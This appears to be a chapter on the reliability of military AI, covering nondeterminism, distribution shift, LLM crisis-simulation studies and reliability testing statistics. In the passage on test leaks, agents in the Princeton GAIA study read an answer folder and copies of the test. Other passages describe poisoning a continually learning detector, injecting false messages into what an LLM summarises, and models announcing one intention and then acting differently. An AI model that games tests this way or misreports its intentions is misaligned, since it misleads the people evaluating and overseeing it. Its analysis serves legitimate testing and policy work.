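Even with the temperature at 0, where there is no random draw, a language model often produces different text for the same question. This happens because computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can change its result. In double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ gives 0 because the computer rounds 10¹⁶ + 1 to 10¹⁶ before subtracting, while 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ + 1 gives 1. Language models commonly use much coarser formats, such as bfloat16, in which even 256 + 1 gives 256.

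Rounding would not affect repeatability if the computer always added the numbers in the same order. But a server usually processes requests from many users together, in a batch, and the fastest way to divide a long sum among the parts of a chip depends on the size of the batch. The chip may split each sum into pieces and combine them at the end when the batch has four requests, but leave each sum whole when it has 200. The rounding errors in processing the officer's question can therefore differ slightly between busy and quiet hours.

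*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, identifies this changing load as the main reason models' answers vary at temperature 0. The company's researchers gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, but the texts differed from there on.

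The company then rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the size of the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The change made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the faster of two repeatable versions. Even with the fix, a different chip or software version may still give a different result.

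A tiny rounding error can change which token a model picks when two are almost tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show a case in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. They gave four small models the same problems at temperature 0 on 12 set-ups, which differed in the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size. For one model, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. On a larger set of problems, its accuracy varied by only about one point. Using a 32-bit format instead of bfloat16 removed almost all the variation.

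Yuan and colleagues attribute the variation to the order in which the parts of a chip add numbers, which depends on how the chip schedules its work. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this and blames batch size, pointing out that a chip which repeats one large multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result every time. Yuan and colleagues changed the batch size and the hardware in their experiment, so their results fit either explanation. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) also attributes variation in outputs on a single chip to batch size. An armed force that runs a model on its own servers needs to know the cause to choose which repair to install. A force that rents a model from a company has to rely on the company to make the repair.

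### Small changes in the input

A recognition program might give each picture a score between 0 and 1, and report a tank if the score is above 0.5 and a lorry otherwise. One frame of a video scores 0.51, so the program reports a tank. In the next frame, the shadow of a branch has moved across the turret and the score is 0.49, so the program reports a lorry. A person watching the video sees the same vehicle throughout. The program is fully repeatable, since it would give the same answers if it were given the same frames again, but a camera on a moving drone will never record those frames again.

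The chance of at least one error also grows with the number of images. Stadelmann's *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* describes a system for inspecting industrial parts that is right about 95% of individual images. If one part needs 30 images and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%. Successive video frames of one vehicle look much alike, so a recognition program would probably make fewer separate errors but repeat each one over several frames. Averaging the program's scores across frames helps when a shadow passes in half a second, but does little when the vehicle looks misleading for a whole minute.

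Language models are similarly sensitive to wording. Two officers describing the same crisis will use different words and list the facts in a different order, so the model receives two different inputs and may answer them differently.

### Simulated military crises

*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) studies this variation in war games. The researchers gave five models an invented crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan and asked for free-text advice to the American president. They collected 20 answers at a time, at a temperature of 1, and compared every pair with a program that scores differences in meaning from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. In a trial of the method, replacing words with synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, while changing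 the meaning of a text produced 0.37. The researchers treated 0.25 as a sign of a real difference, and all five models exceeded it.

GPT-4's answers varied most. In one, it advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops for now. In another, it advised spending $200 million on faster delivery of automated defences and allowing crews to use flares and sound cannons. Both answers also proposed going to the United Nations, and a president could reasonably follow both. A high score therefore means that the advice differed, but doesn't establish that any of it was bad.

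Lower temperatures reduced the differences, but even at 0.2 the OpenAI models' answers differed more than the researchers expected from answers with the same meaning. The researchers then set the temperature to 0 and reworded the question in 20 ways that kept its meaning. The answers varied about as much as they had at 0.2 with one wording, except for GPT-4's, which varied less. Rounding on the servers may have caused some of this variation, and the experiment did not separate its effect from that of the wording.

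In an earlier experiment, reported in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), models and human experts playing a US–China war game agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. How aggressive the models were depended on which model the researchers used and whether they asked it to write out a discussion among the players or only to state the team's actions.

Those models are now old. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight more recent ones on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. Changing the country the model was advising and adding sentences to the scenarios produced 9,514 prompts, and each model received every prompt five times at a temperature of 1. In the scenarios about escalation, the model chose among five options, from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons.

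| Model | All five runs agree | Runs mix nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

Five identical answers in a row is a strict standard, because a model that gives its most common answer 84% of the time will meet it in only 42% of cases (0.84⁵). The mixed answers are more worrying. In about a quarter of the escalation prompts, an officer could have received a nuclear or a non-nuclear recommendation depending on the run. "Nuclear" includes threats, which were far more common than use. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers.

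The researchers shuffled the order of the options before each run, so the five inputs were not strictly identical, which probably explains part of the disagreement. In the escalation scenarios, models chose each position on the list between 16.5% and 22.7% of the time, close to the 20% expected if position had no effect. But in two-option questions about arms control, Llama picked the second option 65% of the time. The study also has no human comparison, and five colonels, or one colonel asked on five different days, might disagree just as often.

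The models' answers also changed with the scenario. On average across the eight models, 31% of answers included a nuclear threat or nuclear use when the model advised North Korea, compared with 10% when it advised the United States. Some of this difference may be justified, since real states have different nuclear doctrines, and many of the answers about China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. It is harder to justify the effect of adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike. These sentences raised the share of answers with a nuclear threat or nuclear use by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for GPT and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models.

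Jensen and colleagues measured agreement among fixed options, while Shrivastava and colleagues compared free text, so we cannot tell from the two studies whether newer models vary less than older ones. Both show that a single run is weak evidence of how a model will behave. A consistent model is also not necessarily a restrained one. Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios, and it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

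### Conditions the model has not met

A machine-learning model in effect draws a curve through its training examples and reads its answers off the curve. Stadelmann explains that this goes wrong away from the examples because the curve continues through regions without data, so the model still produces an answer there and usually reports it with confidence. An engineer can write a rule that stops a program when a sensor reading is missing, but it is much harder to write one for a scene that differs from everything in the training data.

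Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system is trained or tested and those in which it is used. It can reduce reliability without any change to the software. Suppose a detector finds 95% of vehicles on dry ground and 60% in snow. In a test where 90% of the vehicles are on dry ground and the rest are in snow, it finds 91.5% of them. In a winter campaign where 80% are in snow, it finds 67%.

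The shift can also be in how often something occurs. Suppose the detector correctly reports 95% of tanks and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for tanks. If half of all vehicles on a road are tanks, 99% of its reports are right. Once most of the tanks have left and only one vehicle in 1,000 is a tank, about 9% of its reports are right, even if every lorry looks exactly like the lorries in the training data.

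*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes how testing can add to the problem. In its hypothetical example, developers train a weapon on images from many climates but test it only in temperate Europe. Each adjustment that improves its test results may make it worse in the tropics, even though the training data included tropical scenes. The paper also imagines a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. These scenarios are plausible but not based on measurements, and armed forces rarely publish how far a system's accuracy fell when it moved to a new front.

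Engineers can retrain the model on examples from the new conditions. They can also run several models side by side and treat disagreement among them as a warning that the input is unfamiliar. Stadelmann lists such methods but says that they often need a lot of computing power and expertise, that many commercial systems do not use these methods, and that none removes the problem. A commander can also keep the system to conditions in which it has been tested, which is simple for a harbour gun and much harder for a drone that crosses three kinds of terrain in one flight.

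### An enemy who chooses the input

Small changes to a picture can confuse software much more when an enemy chooses them than when weather causes them. Suppose a program recognises a tank by multiplying the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by either +1 or −1 and adding up the results. If haze makes each pixel one unit brighter or darker at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically moves by about 100, the square root of 10,000. An enemy who knows the multipliers can change each pixel by the same one unit but make every change push the total towards a wrong answer, which moves it by 10,000.

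Real networks are more complicated than this, and someone painting a vehicle cannot control every pixel that a moving camera will record, so camouflage helps much less than the sum suggests. But even without knowing how the program works, the enemy can put out ten kinds of decoy, see which ones draw fire and make more of those.

*When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, an opinion piece in Homeland Security Newswire by Ayeza Areej of the Centre for Aerospace and Security Studies in Islamabad, lists camouflage, deception and electronic warfare as ways to distort what an AI system observes. It gives no test results. A second kind of sensor makes deception harder, since an inflatable tank may look real to a camera but has no warm engine for a thermal sensor to detect. The enemy can add a heater, but each extra layer of deception takes more money and time. Similarly, if the enemy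 plants a false radio message among 50 real ones, a language model that summarises them may repeat it as fact.

### Updates and learning after deployment

An update that raises a model's average accuracy can still make it worse on particular inputs. Suppose the old version of a recognition program misreads 100 of 1,000 test pictures and the new version misreads 60. The update may have corrected 70 of the old errors and introduced 30 new ones. Operators who had learned that the old version confused fuel lorries with rocket launchers now have to find out which objects the new one confuses.

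A model's answers can also change when the model has not been updated. If the company that runs it moves it to different chips or changes the surrounding software, its calculations are rounded differently, which changes some of the answers. Users can ask for a fixed version, keep the old one available, and test both on the same few hundred inputs before they switch, though this catches changes only on those inputs. The rules on testing and fielding determine whether a changed system needs fresh approval.

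Most models stop learning once they are in use, because their developers fix the internal values at the end of training, but some systems can keep learning from new data. Two identical copies of such a system can come to behave differently if one is used on a front with many civilian vehicles and the other on a front with almost none. Soldiers who move from one copy to the other then can't rely on what they learned about the first.

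An enemy can exploit continued learning too. Imagine an air-defence program that raises an alarm when an object flies more than 20% faster than its running average for harmless traffic. After each harmless flight, the program moves that average a tenth of the way towards the flight's speed. The average starts at 50 kilometres an hour, so the alarm limit is 60. The enemy sends over a series of unarmed drone flights, each 18% faster than the current average, starting at 59 kilometres an hour. Each flight raises the average by 1.8%. With no other traffic, the alarm limit reaches about 122 kilometres an hour after 40 flights, and an armed drone at 110 passes without an alarm.

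Areej argues that approval before deployment means less for such a system, because its behaviour may change after approval. She proposes limits on where adaptive weapons may operate, continuous monitoring, and a reliable way to switch them off. Her article identifies no weapon that already adapts in this way. It describes a claim from June 2026 that ten Ukrainian drones attacked Russian soldiers after losing their communications link. It also describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July and apparently had no antenna for an operator's signals. If those accounts are right, some drones now choose targets alone, whereas CSIS had found none doing so in the spring. They would still be fixed systems that apply in flight what they learned before take-off.

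### Several systems at once

Systems that behave predictably alone can behave surprisingly together. Suppose two opposing jammers each transmit with 10% more power than the other last used. An engineer who tested either one alone would see a small, sensible response. But when the two face each other, the power rises almost sevenfold after 20 steps (1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7), even though neither machine has malfunctioned or acted randomly.

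In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) studied how language models interact. Eight invented nations, all run by the same model in any one game, chose from 27 actions on each of 14 simulated days. The actions ranged from trade talks to nuclear strikes. After each day, another model summarised the consequences, and every nation received the summary as input for the next day, so one unusual choice on the second day could affect all eight nations on the third. The researchers ran the game with five models and found arms races, sudden escalation that was hard to predict and, in rare cases, nuclear attacks.

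Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of this experiment to see whether ordinary users could reduce escalation in the game. They used one small model, Mistral-7B, and ran ten games for each change. At a temperature of 1, the average escalation score was 6.37 and scores ranged from about 1 to 12. At 0.01, the average was 3.33 and the range was about 1 to 5. Part of the fall in the average may come from the scoring, which gives a nuclear attack 60 points and a peace offer −2. A lower temperature removes rare choices, some of which add many points to the score.

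An instruction to think about de-escalation before acting worked even better, lowering the score by 57% to 2.76 and eliminating nuclear attacks from the ten games. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their result suggests that a careful user can reduce a known tendency with little effort. But they added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800, and if so few words can halve escalation, a similarly short addition by another officer might increase it. The score also doesn't measure whether the nations achieved their aims, as Elbaum and Panter acknowledge, so a model that gave in to every demand would do well on it.

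In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two opposing nuclear powers in 21 games. On every turn, each model predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Payne scored the actions on a scale where 125 marks the first nuclear threats, 450 the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 all-out nuclear war.

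The median of GPT-5.2's highest scores was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the difference. Still, anyone who had studied the model only in games without a deadline would have badly misjudged it in the others, and its opponents did misjudge it. In one game, after GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns, Gemini noted its habit of threatening more than it carried out and predicted a conventional attack. On the next turn, GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign.

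An accident programmed into the game then turned that campaign into all-out war. Payne had set the game to occasionally replace a player's choice with a more violent one and to tell only that player. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars came about this way. The opponent saw only the attack, much as the other side in a real crisis would see a missile without knowing whether anyone had meant to launch it. Changing a single model would not remove this source of variation, but a communication line between the two sides might, if each believed what the other said.

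### Why repeatability is not enough

The fix by Thinking Machines Lab makes a model give the same answer whenever it receives exactly the same input. On a battlefield, the same input rarely occurs twice. Even a small greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. The tank that a drone filmed yesterday stands at a different angle today, in different light and with fresh mud on its side. A commander needs the program to give the same answer for every picture that shows a tank, a property called robustness.

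Repeatability is still worth the trouble in some cases. After an accident, investigators who have the recorded input, the exact version of the model and the same hardware can run the system again and reproduce the failure. Engineers can then check whether a correction removed the fault, without the risk that the second run succeeded by chance. For a language model on a busy server, the investigators would also need the repaired software or a record of the batch.

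Forcing a model to give one answer can hide useful information. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic models, although it cites a finding by Atil and colleagues that accuracy can vary by double-digit percentages between runs even at temperature 0. Shrivastava and colleagues cite research in which disagreement among repeated answers helped identify statements that a model had made up. At temperature 0, with rounding differences between runs eliminated, a model will answer "hold" every time, whether "hold" leads "withdraw" by 99 to 1 or by 51 to 49. An officer who asks ten times at a higher temperature, wording the question differently each time, has some chance of noticing how close the decision was.

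## How reliability is measured and how much testing it takes

Ten answers from a language model may be enough to show that it switches between "hold" and "withdraw", but showing that it gives sound advice 99 times in 100 takes hundreds of trials. Someone also has to write down what counts as a success before the trials begin.

### Writing a requirement that testers can use

"The gun must identify drones reliably" gives testers nothing to count. Engineers turn reliability into a number, the chance that a system will do its job without failing over a stated period and in stated conditions. A usable requirement fills in each part of that definition and adds how confident the test should make the buyer. For the anti-drone gun that swung its barrel over its own platoon, it might look like this:

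| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Function | Label every small drone within 800 metres as friendly or hostile |
| Conditions | Day or night, rain up to 10 millimetres an hour, truck parked, no jamming |
| Duration | 12 hours without a restart |
| Failure | A wrong label, a label that takes over three seconds, or a barrel that passes over a friendly soldier |
| Probability of success | 99% for each drone that approaches |
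| Confidence | 90% |

Whether an event counts as a failure can depend on how failure is defined. The manufacturer's technician said nothing had gone wrong that night, because the gun had followed the quadcopter and had not fired, but the same swing is a failure under the definition in the table. The result also depends on the conditions specified. A gun that mislabels every drone during jamming could still pass this test, because the requirement doesn't cover jamming.

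*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains that failure rates are harder to measure for AI agents. An agent may reach the right result in an unsafe way, and people may disagree about whether it failed. It may also encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance, so there is no fixed set of demands over which to calculate a failure rate.

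### From hours to probabilities

For equipment that runs for hours at a time, engineers often quote the mean time between failures (MTBF). If failures occur at a constant rate, the probability that the equipment runs for a time *t* without one is:

R(*t*) = exp(−*t*/MTBF)

A sight with a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 100 hours has a 1 in 6,000 chance of failing in any given minute. Its chance of getting through a 12-hour night (720 minutes) without failing is (1 − 1/6,000)⁷²⁰, or 88.7%, and exp(−12/100) gives the same figure. Its chance of lasting 100 hours is only 37%.

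A constant failure rate means the sight is no more likely to fail in its hundredth hour than in its first. Testers who assume this can run 100 sights for one hour each and count the result as 100 hours of testing. That shortcut would have been useless for finding the Patriot's clock error, because 100 batteries run for an hour each would have shown almost none of the drift that built up in one battery over 100 hours.

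Many tasks succeed only if every step works. A drone may have to find a vehicle, identify it, keep the camera on it, steer into it and set off the charge. If each of these five steps succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole attack succeeds 0.95⁵ = 77% of the time. For the attack to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99% of the time. The overall success rate is higher than 77% if the steps tend to fail together, for instance because fog disrupts several of them. Over a longer task of 50 steps, a software agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes without a mistake in only 61% of cases, so it needs a way to notice and correct its errors.

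### How many trials without a failure

Suppose a system's true reliability is *R*. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is *R*ⁿ. A buyer who wants confidence *C* asks for a test so long that a system with a reliability of only *R* would pass it no more than 1 − *C* of the time. Setting *R*ⁿ equal to 1 − *C* and solving for *n* gives:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*), rounded up

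Quality engineers call this the success run theorem. In its most familiar case, quoted by Jose (2023) in *Deriving the Success Run Theorem*, 22 samples without a failure show 90% reliability at 90% confidence. Reducing the permitted failure rate to a tenth requires roughly ten times as many samples.

If the plan allows one failure, the chance of passing also includes the chance of exactly one failure, so *n* must satisfy *R*ⁿ + *n*(1 − *R*)*R*ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 1 − *C*.

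| Reliability to show | Confidence | Trials if none fails | Trials if one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 22 | 38 |
| 99% | 90% | 230 | 388 |
| 99% | 95% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A single failure therefore increases the number of trials needed by 60 to 70%. Testers have to set the number of allowable failures in advance, as ReliaSoft, a maker of reliability software, describes in its manual. If they plan 230 trials, see one failure and only then decide to go on to 388, a system with a true reliability of 99% gets two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 10% to almost 15%. If engineers repair the fault that caused the failure, the system has changed, and strictly speaking the count of trials starts again at zero.

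A good system can also fail the test. One that works 99.9% of the time, failing a tenth as often as the requirement allows, still has a 21% chance of at least one failure in 230 trials. In its chapter *Reliability Demonstration Plans*, the British Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems (R&M means reliability and maintainability) calls the chance of rejecting good equipment the producer's risk and the chance of accepting bad equipment the consumer's risk. Its example is an artillery fuze. The buyer requires a fuze that works in at least 70% of firings, and the supplier offers one that works in about 84%. A test of seven firings that rejects the fuze at the second failure gives each side a 32% risk. Sixty firings, with rejection at the fourteenth failure, reduce both risks to 10%.

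A sequential plan can save time by letting testers stop as soon as the result is clear. In one plan in the manual, a buyer who needs an MTBF of at least 100 hours accepts the equipment after 440 hours without a failure and rejects it if the third failure comes within 70 hours. Until the results support either decision, the test continues, for at most 2,060 hours.

### When targets are rare

When most of the tanks have left a road, most of the vehicles that a good detector identifies as tanks can be lorries. The same problem affects any search for something rare. Suppose a drone photographs 10,000 objects, of which 10 are rocket launchers, and its classifier correctly identifies 99% of the launchers and 99% of the other objects. It will flag about 110 objects as launchers, and about 100 of those will be something else.

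- True alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- False alarms: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9
- Share of alarms that are true: 9.9 / 109.8 = 9%

Overall accuracy does not show this, because a program that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.9% of the objects and still find no launchers. Even finding all ten launchers would raise the share of alarms that are true to only 9.1%.

Almost all the improvement has to come from fewer false alarms. For nine alarms in ten to be true, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one of the 9,990 harmless objects, a rate of 0.011%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is this low, testers would need to run the classifier on about 27,000 photographs of harmless objects without a single false alarm. They would also have to collect photographs of launchers deliberately, because 10,000 photographs taken at random would include only about ten launchers.

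A second check is often cheaper. If a thermal sensor is also right 99% of the time and examines only the 110 objects the camera flagged, about 9.8 launchers and one harmless object remain, so 91% of the remaining alarms are true. This works only if the sensor and the camera make different mistakes. A farm trailer with a warm engine and a long pipe on top, for example, may fool both.

### Missed threats and false alarms

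Classifiers usually give each object a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other. If the scores of launchers and of harmless objects each follow a bell curve of the same width, the classifier above could work at any of these settings:

| Launchers found | Expected misses among 10 | Expected false alarms | Alarms that are true |
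|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 590 | 2% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 100 | 9% |
| 90% | 1 | 4 | 71% |

The best setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A ship under attack may sink if the program misses one missile, while a false alarm wastes an interceptor. In a strike on lorries behind the front, a false alarm may kill a family. If a miss is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, the expected harm is lowest when the program raises an alarm for every object whose probability of being a target exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). If *k* = 99, which is perhaps right for the ship, the cut-off is 1%. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, *k* = 1/9 and the cut-off is 90%.

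Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that armed forces must decide before a battle how to balance false alarms against missed threats. In his example, intelligence links a threat to a white van, and soldiers then see a white van. They can consider its movements and the time of day, but some risk of shooting at a harmless van or letting a dangerous one through will remain. Santoro says that operators under time pressure cannot decide consistently how much of each risk to accept. He assigns that decision to doctrine, rules of engagement, and legal and political accountability. He also responds to the objection that battles are too varied for any model, saying that a situation too unusual for a model trained on a great deal of data will probably be too unusual for a hurried human as well.

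Santoro is right about *k*, which is a judgement about harm that a government can make in peacetime and defend in public. But the probability that a particular van is dangerous depends on how many vans on that road carry fighters that day. Even if *k* stays the same, a threshold that suited last week's traffic can produce mostly false alarms this week, so someone near the front has to keep the estimate up to date. Santoro also assumes that the operator knows no more than the system does, but a soldier may have just heard on the radio that a white van is collecting the wounded, which no threshold can take into account.

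### Average success and success every time

If each attempt is independent, a system that succeeds 90% of the time has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row. This is the chance that a platoon's plan will work if it uses the system eight times and fails if the system fails once. A system that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest also averages 90%. If it attempts each task eight times, it will succeed every time on 90% of the tasks, and its users can learn which tasks not to give it.

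Researchers write pass^*k* for the chance that all *k* attempts succeed and pass@*k* for the chance that at least one does. For the system that fails at random, pass^8 is 43% and pass@8 is above 99.99%. Pass@8 is useful to a programmer who can try eight versions of some code and keep one that works, but pass^8 is more relevant to a gunner, who cannot undo bad shots.

Even a low error rate can produce several wrong targets when a system generates many of them. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used the language model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign against Iran. They give no error rate. If each target independently had a 99% chance of being correct, about ten would be wrong, and the chance that all 1,000 were right would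 be about 1 in 23,000.

Real models' failures are partly random and partly determined by the task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of test results from the research organisation METR, reports GPT-5's performance on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its average success rate was 50%, and it would succeed eight times out of eight on about a third of all the tasks. If it had instead had a 50% chance of success on every task, that share would have been 0.4%.

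### METR's time horizons

METR uses these tests to express a model's ability as a length of time. It pays skilled people to do each task and records how long they take, then runs the model on the same task six times. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it gives an 80% chance. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can work alone, and models usually finish much faster than people.

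In simplified form, a model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is then *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). For a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours and a β of 0.7, both invented for illustration, the 80% horizon is about 83 minutes, and the 99% horizon would be 51 seconds.

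METR does not publish a 99% horizon. One of the method's main developers explains why in a note on its limits (METR, 2026). The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so even the 80% figure is not fully independent of the 50% one. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, which agrees with the 299 trials in the table above, and far fewer than 1% of those tasks could be faulty. If 2% were impossible to complete because they were broken, no model could reach 99%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% ones, but this is an extrapolation.

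Even the 50% figures are rough. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* objects that the original test had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models' horizons fell in 2025. METR has since enlarged the set, but it is again too limited for current models. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

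For a military staff, the choice of tasks is a bigger problem than the width of the intervals. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen, so a model with a horizon of many hours may be unreliable at a ten-minute job such as marking unit positions on a map.

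### Measuring the reliability of AI agents

Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton, tried to measure reliability separately from ability. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks. GAIA asks questions that require web searches and work with files, and τ-bench simulates the customer service of an airline. Each model tried every task five times, at temperature 0 where its settings allowed this. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%. They calculated twelve measures in four groups:

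| Group | What it measures | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, actions and cost | Modest, and smaller models often match larger ones |
| Robustness | Accuracy after a disturbance, compared with normal accuracy | High after tool faults and format changes, uneven after rewording |
| Predictability | Whether the model's stated confidence matches its success | Better on average, but often poor at picking out the failures |
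| Safety | How often and how badly the model breaks set rules | Fewer violations in recent models, with wrong charges and refunds the most common |

"Predictability" has a narrower meaning here than in military usage. It covers the warning a model gives about itself. The researchers did not test whether users could foresee what the model would do.

A model's confidence figures can be accurate on average without showing which of its answers are right. If a model states 70% confidence in every answer and 70% of its answers are right, it is perfectly calibrated, but an analyst with time to check only three answers in ten can't use those figures to choose which three. On GAIA, the newest models were not clearly better than earlier ones at separating their right answers from their wrong ones, and some were worse. Kreps's proposed rule, under which units act at once on high-confidence identifications,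 depends on this ability.

The researchers measure outcome consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is a task's success rate over the five runs. Five successes give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. (An earlier version of the formula mistakenly gave 0 for every mixed result, which readers spotted.) Five failures also give 1, so a weak model can score well by failing every time. In the results on Princeton's *Benchmark: GAIA*, an agent that answered 12.9% of the questions correctly had the same outcome consistency, 0.84, as one that answered 68.5% correctly. GPT-5.5 answered 62.8% correctly and had a consistency of 0.60.

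The researchers conclude that reliability improved only slightly over two years in which ability rose rapidly. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 agents, while the combined reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The reliability range is narrower partly because an agent that failed every task, and said each time that it had failed, would get full marks for predictability and for consistency of outcomes. Even a poor agent can therefore score high and have little room to improve. The separate measures are more informative, and show real progress in calibration and rule-keeping but much less in performing equally well when a task is repeated.

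### Where the statistics break

The 230 trials in the table show 99% reliability only if the trials are independent and their conditions resemble those of use. Suppose testers make ten flights a day for 23 days. Flights on the same day share light, wind and crew, so their results are correlated. With *m* flights a day and a correlation *r* between flights on the same day, *n* flights give about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*) independent ones. If *r* is 0.2, the 230 flights are equivalent to about 82 independent flights, and 82 flights without a failure show only 97% reliability at 90% confidence. Making five flights a day at several sites would give more information than making ten a day at one site.

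Testers can't assume that a system's failure rate will stay the same against an enemy who adapts. They can estimate how often a classifier fails in ordinary rain, but they can't sample tricks that an enemy hasn't invented yet. Rabanser and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks from their measures. Armed forces use red teams, testers who play the enemy, to search for inputs that cause failures. A successful search proves that a weakness exists but doesn't give a failure rate. It is more useful to record how long the red team needed and what equipment it used, because a weakness found quickly with simple equipment will probably not stay secret for long.

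A computer can simulate 3,000 attacks overnight, but this measures only how reliable the software is in the simulator. If mud on the lens causes 3% of real flights to fail and the simulator contains no mud, the problem will not appear in 3,000 simulated attacks, while 100 real flights have a 95% chance of including at least one such failure. The think tank CNAS (2025) likewise warns that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations. Testers can check the simulator by repeating some of the real flights in it and seeing whether the same ones fail.

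Test questions can also leak. The Princeton team examined how its agents had worked on GAIA and found that they had access to a folder containing the right answers. In many cases, agents had also gone straight to websites that host copies of the test. The team closed these loopholes because a success obtained this way doesn't help predict how an agent will do on the next question. Answer keys can be wrong too. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, and the Princeton team kept only the other 26.

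To prevent such leaks, the Department of Defense (2024) manual on operational tests of AI-enabled systems requires an independent set of test data that developers never see. The set must include unfamiliar examples as well as ones like the training data. According to the manual, training on the same data twice may produce two different models, so trials of one do not automatically count for the other. The manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The department says it will update the manual when test procedures for these mature.

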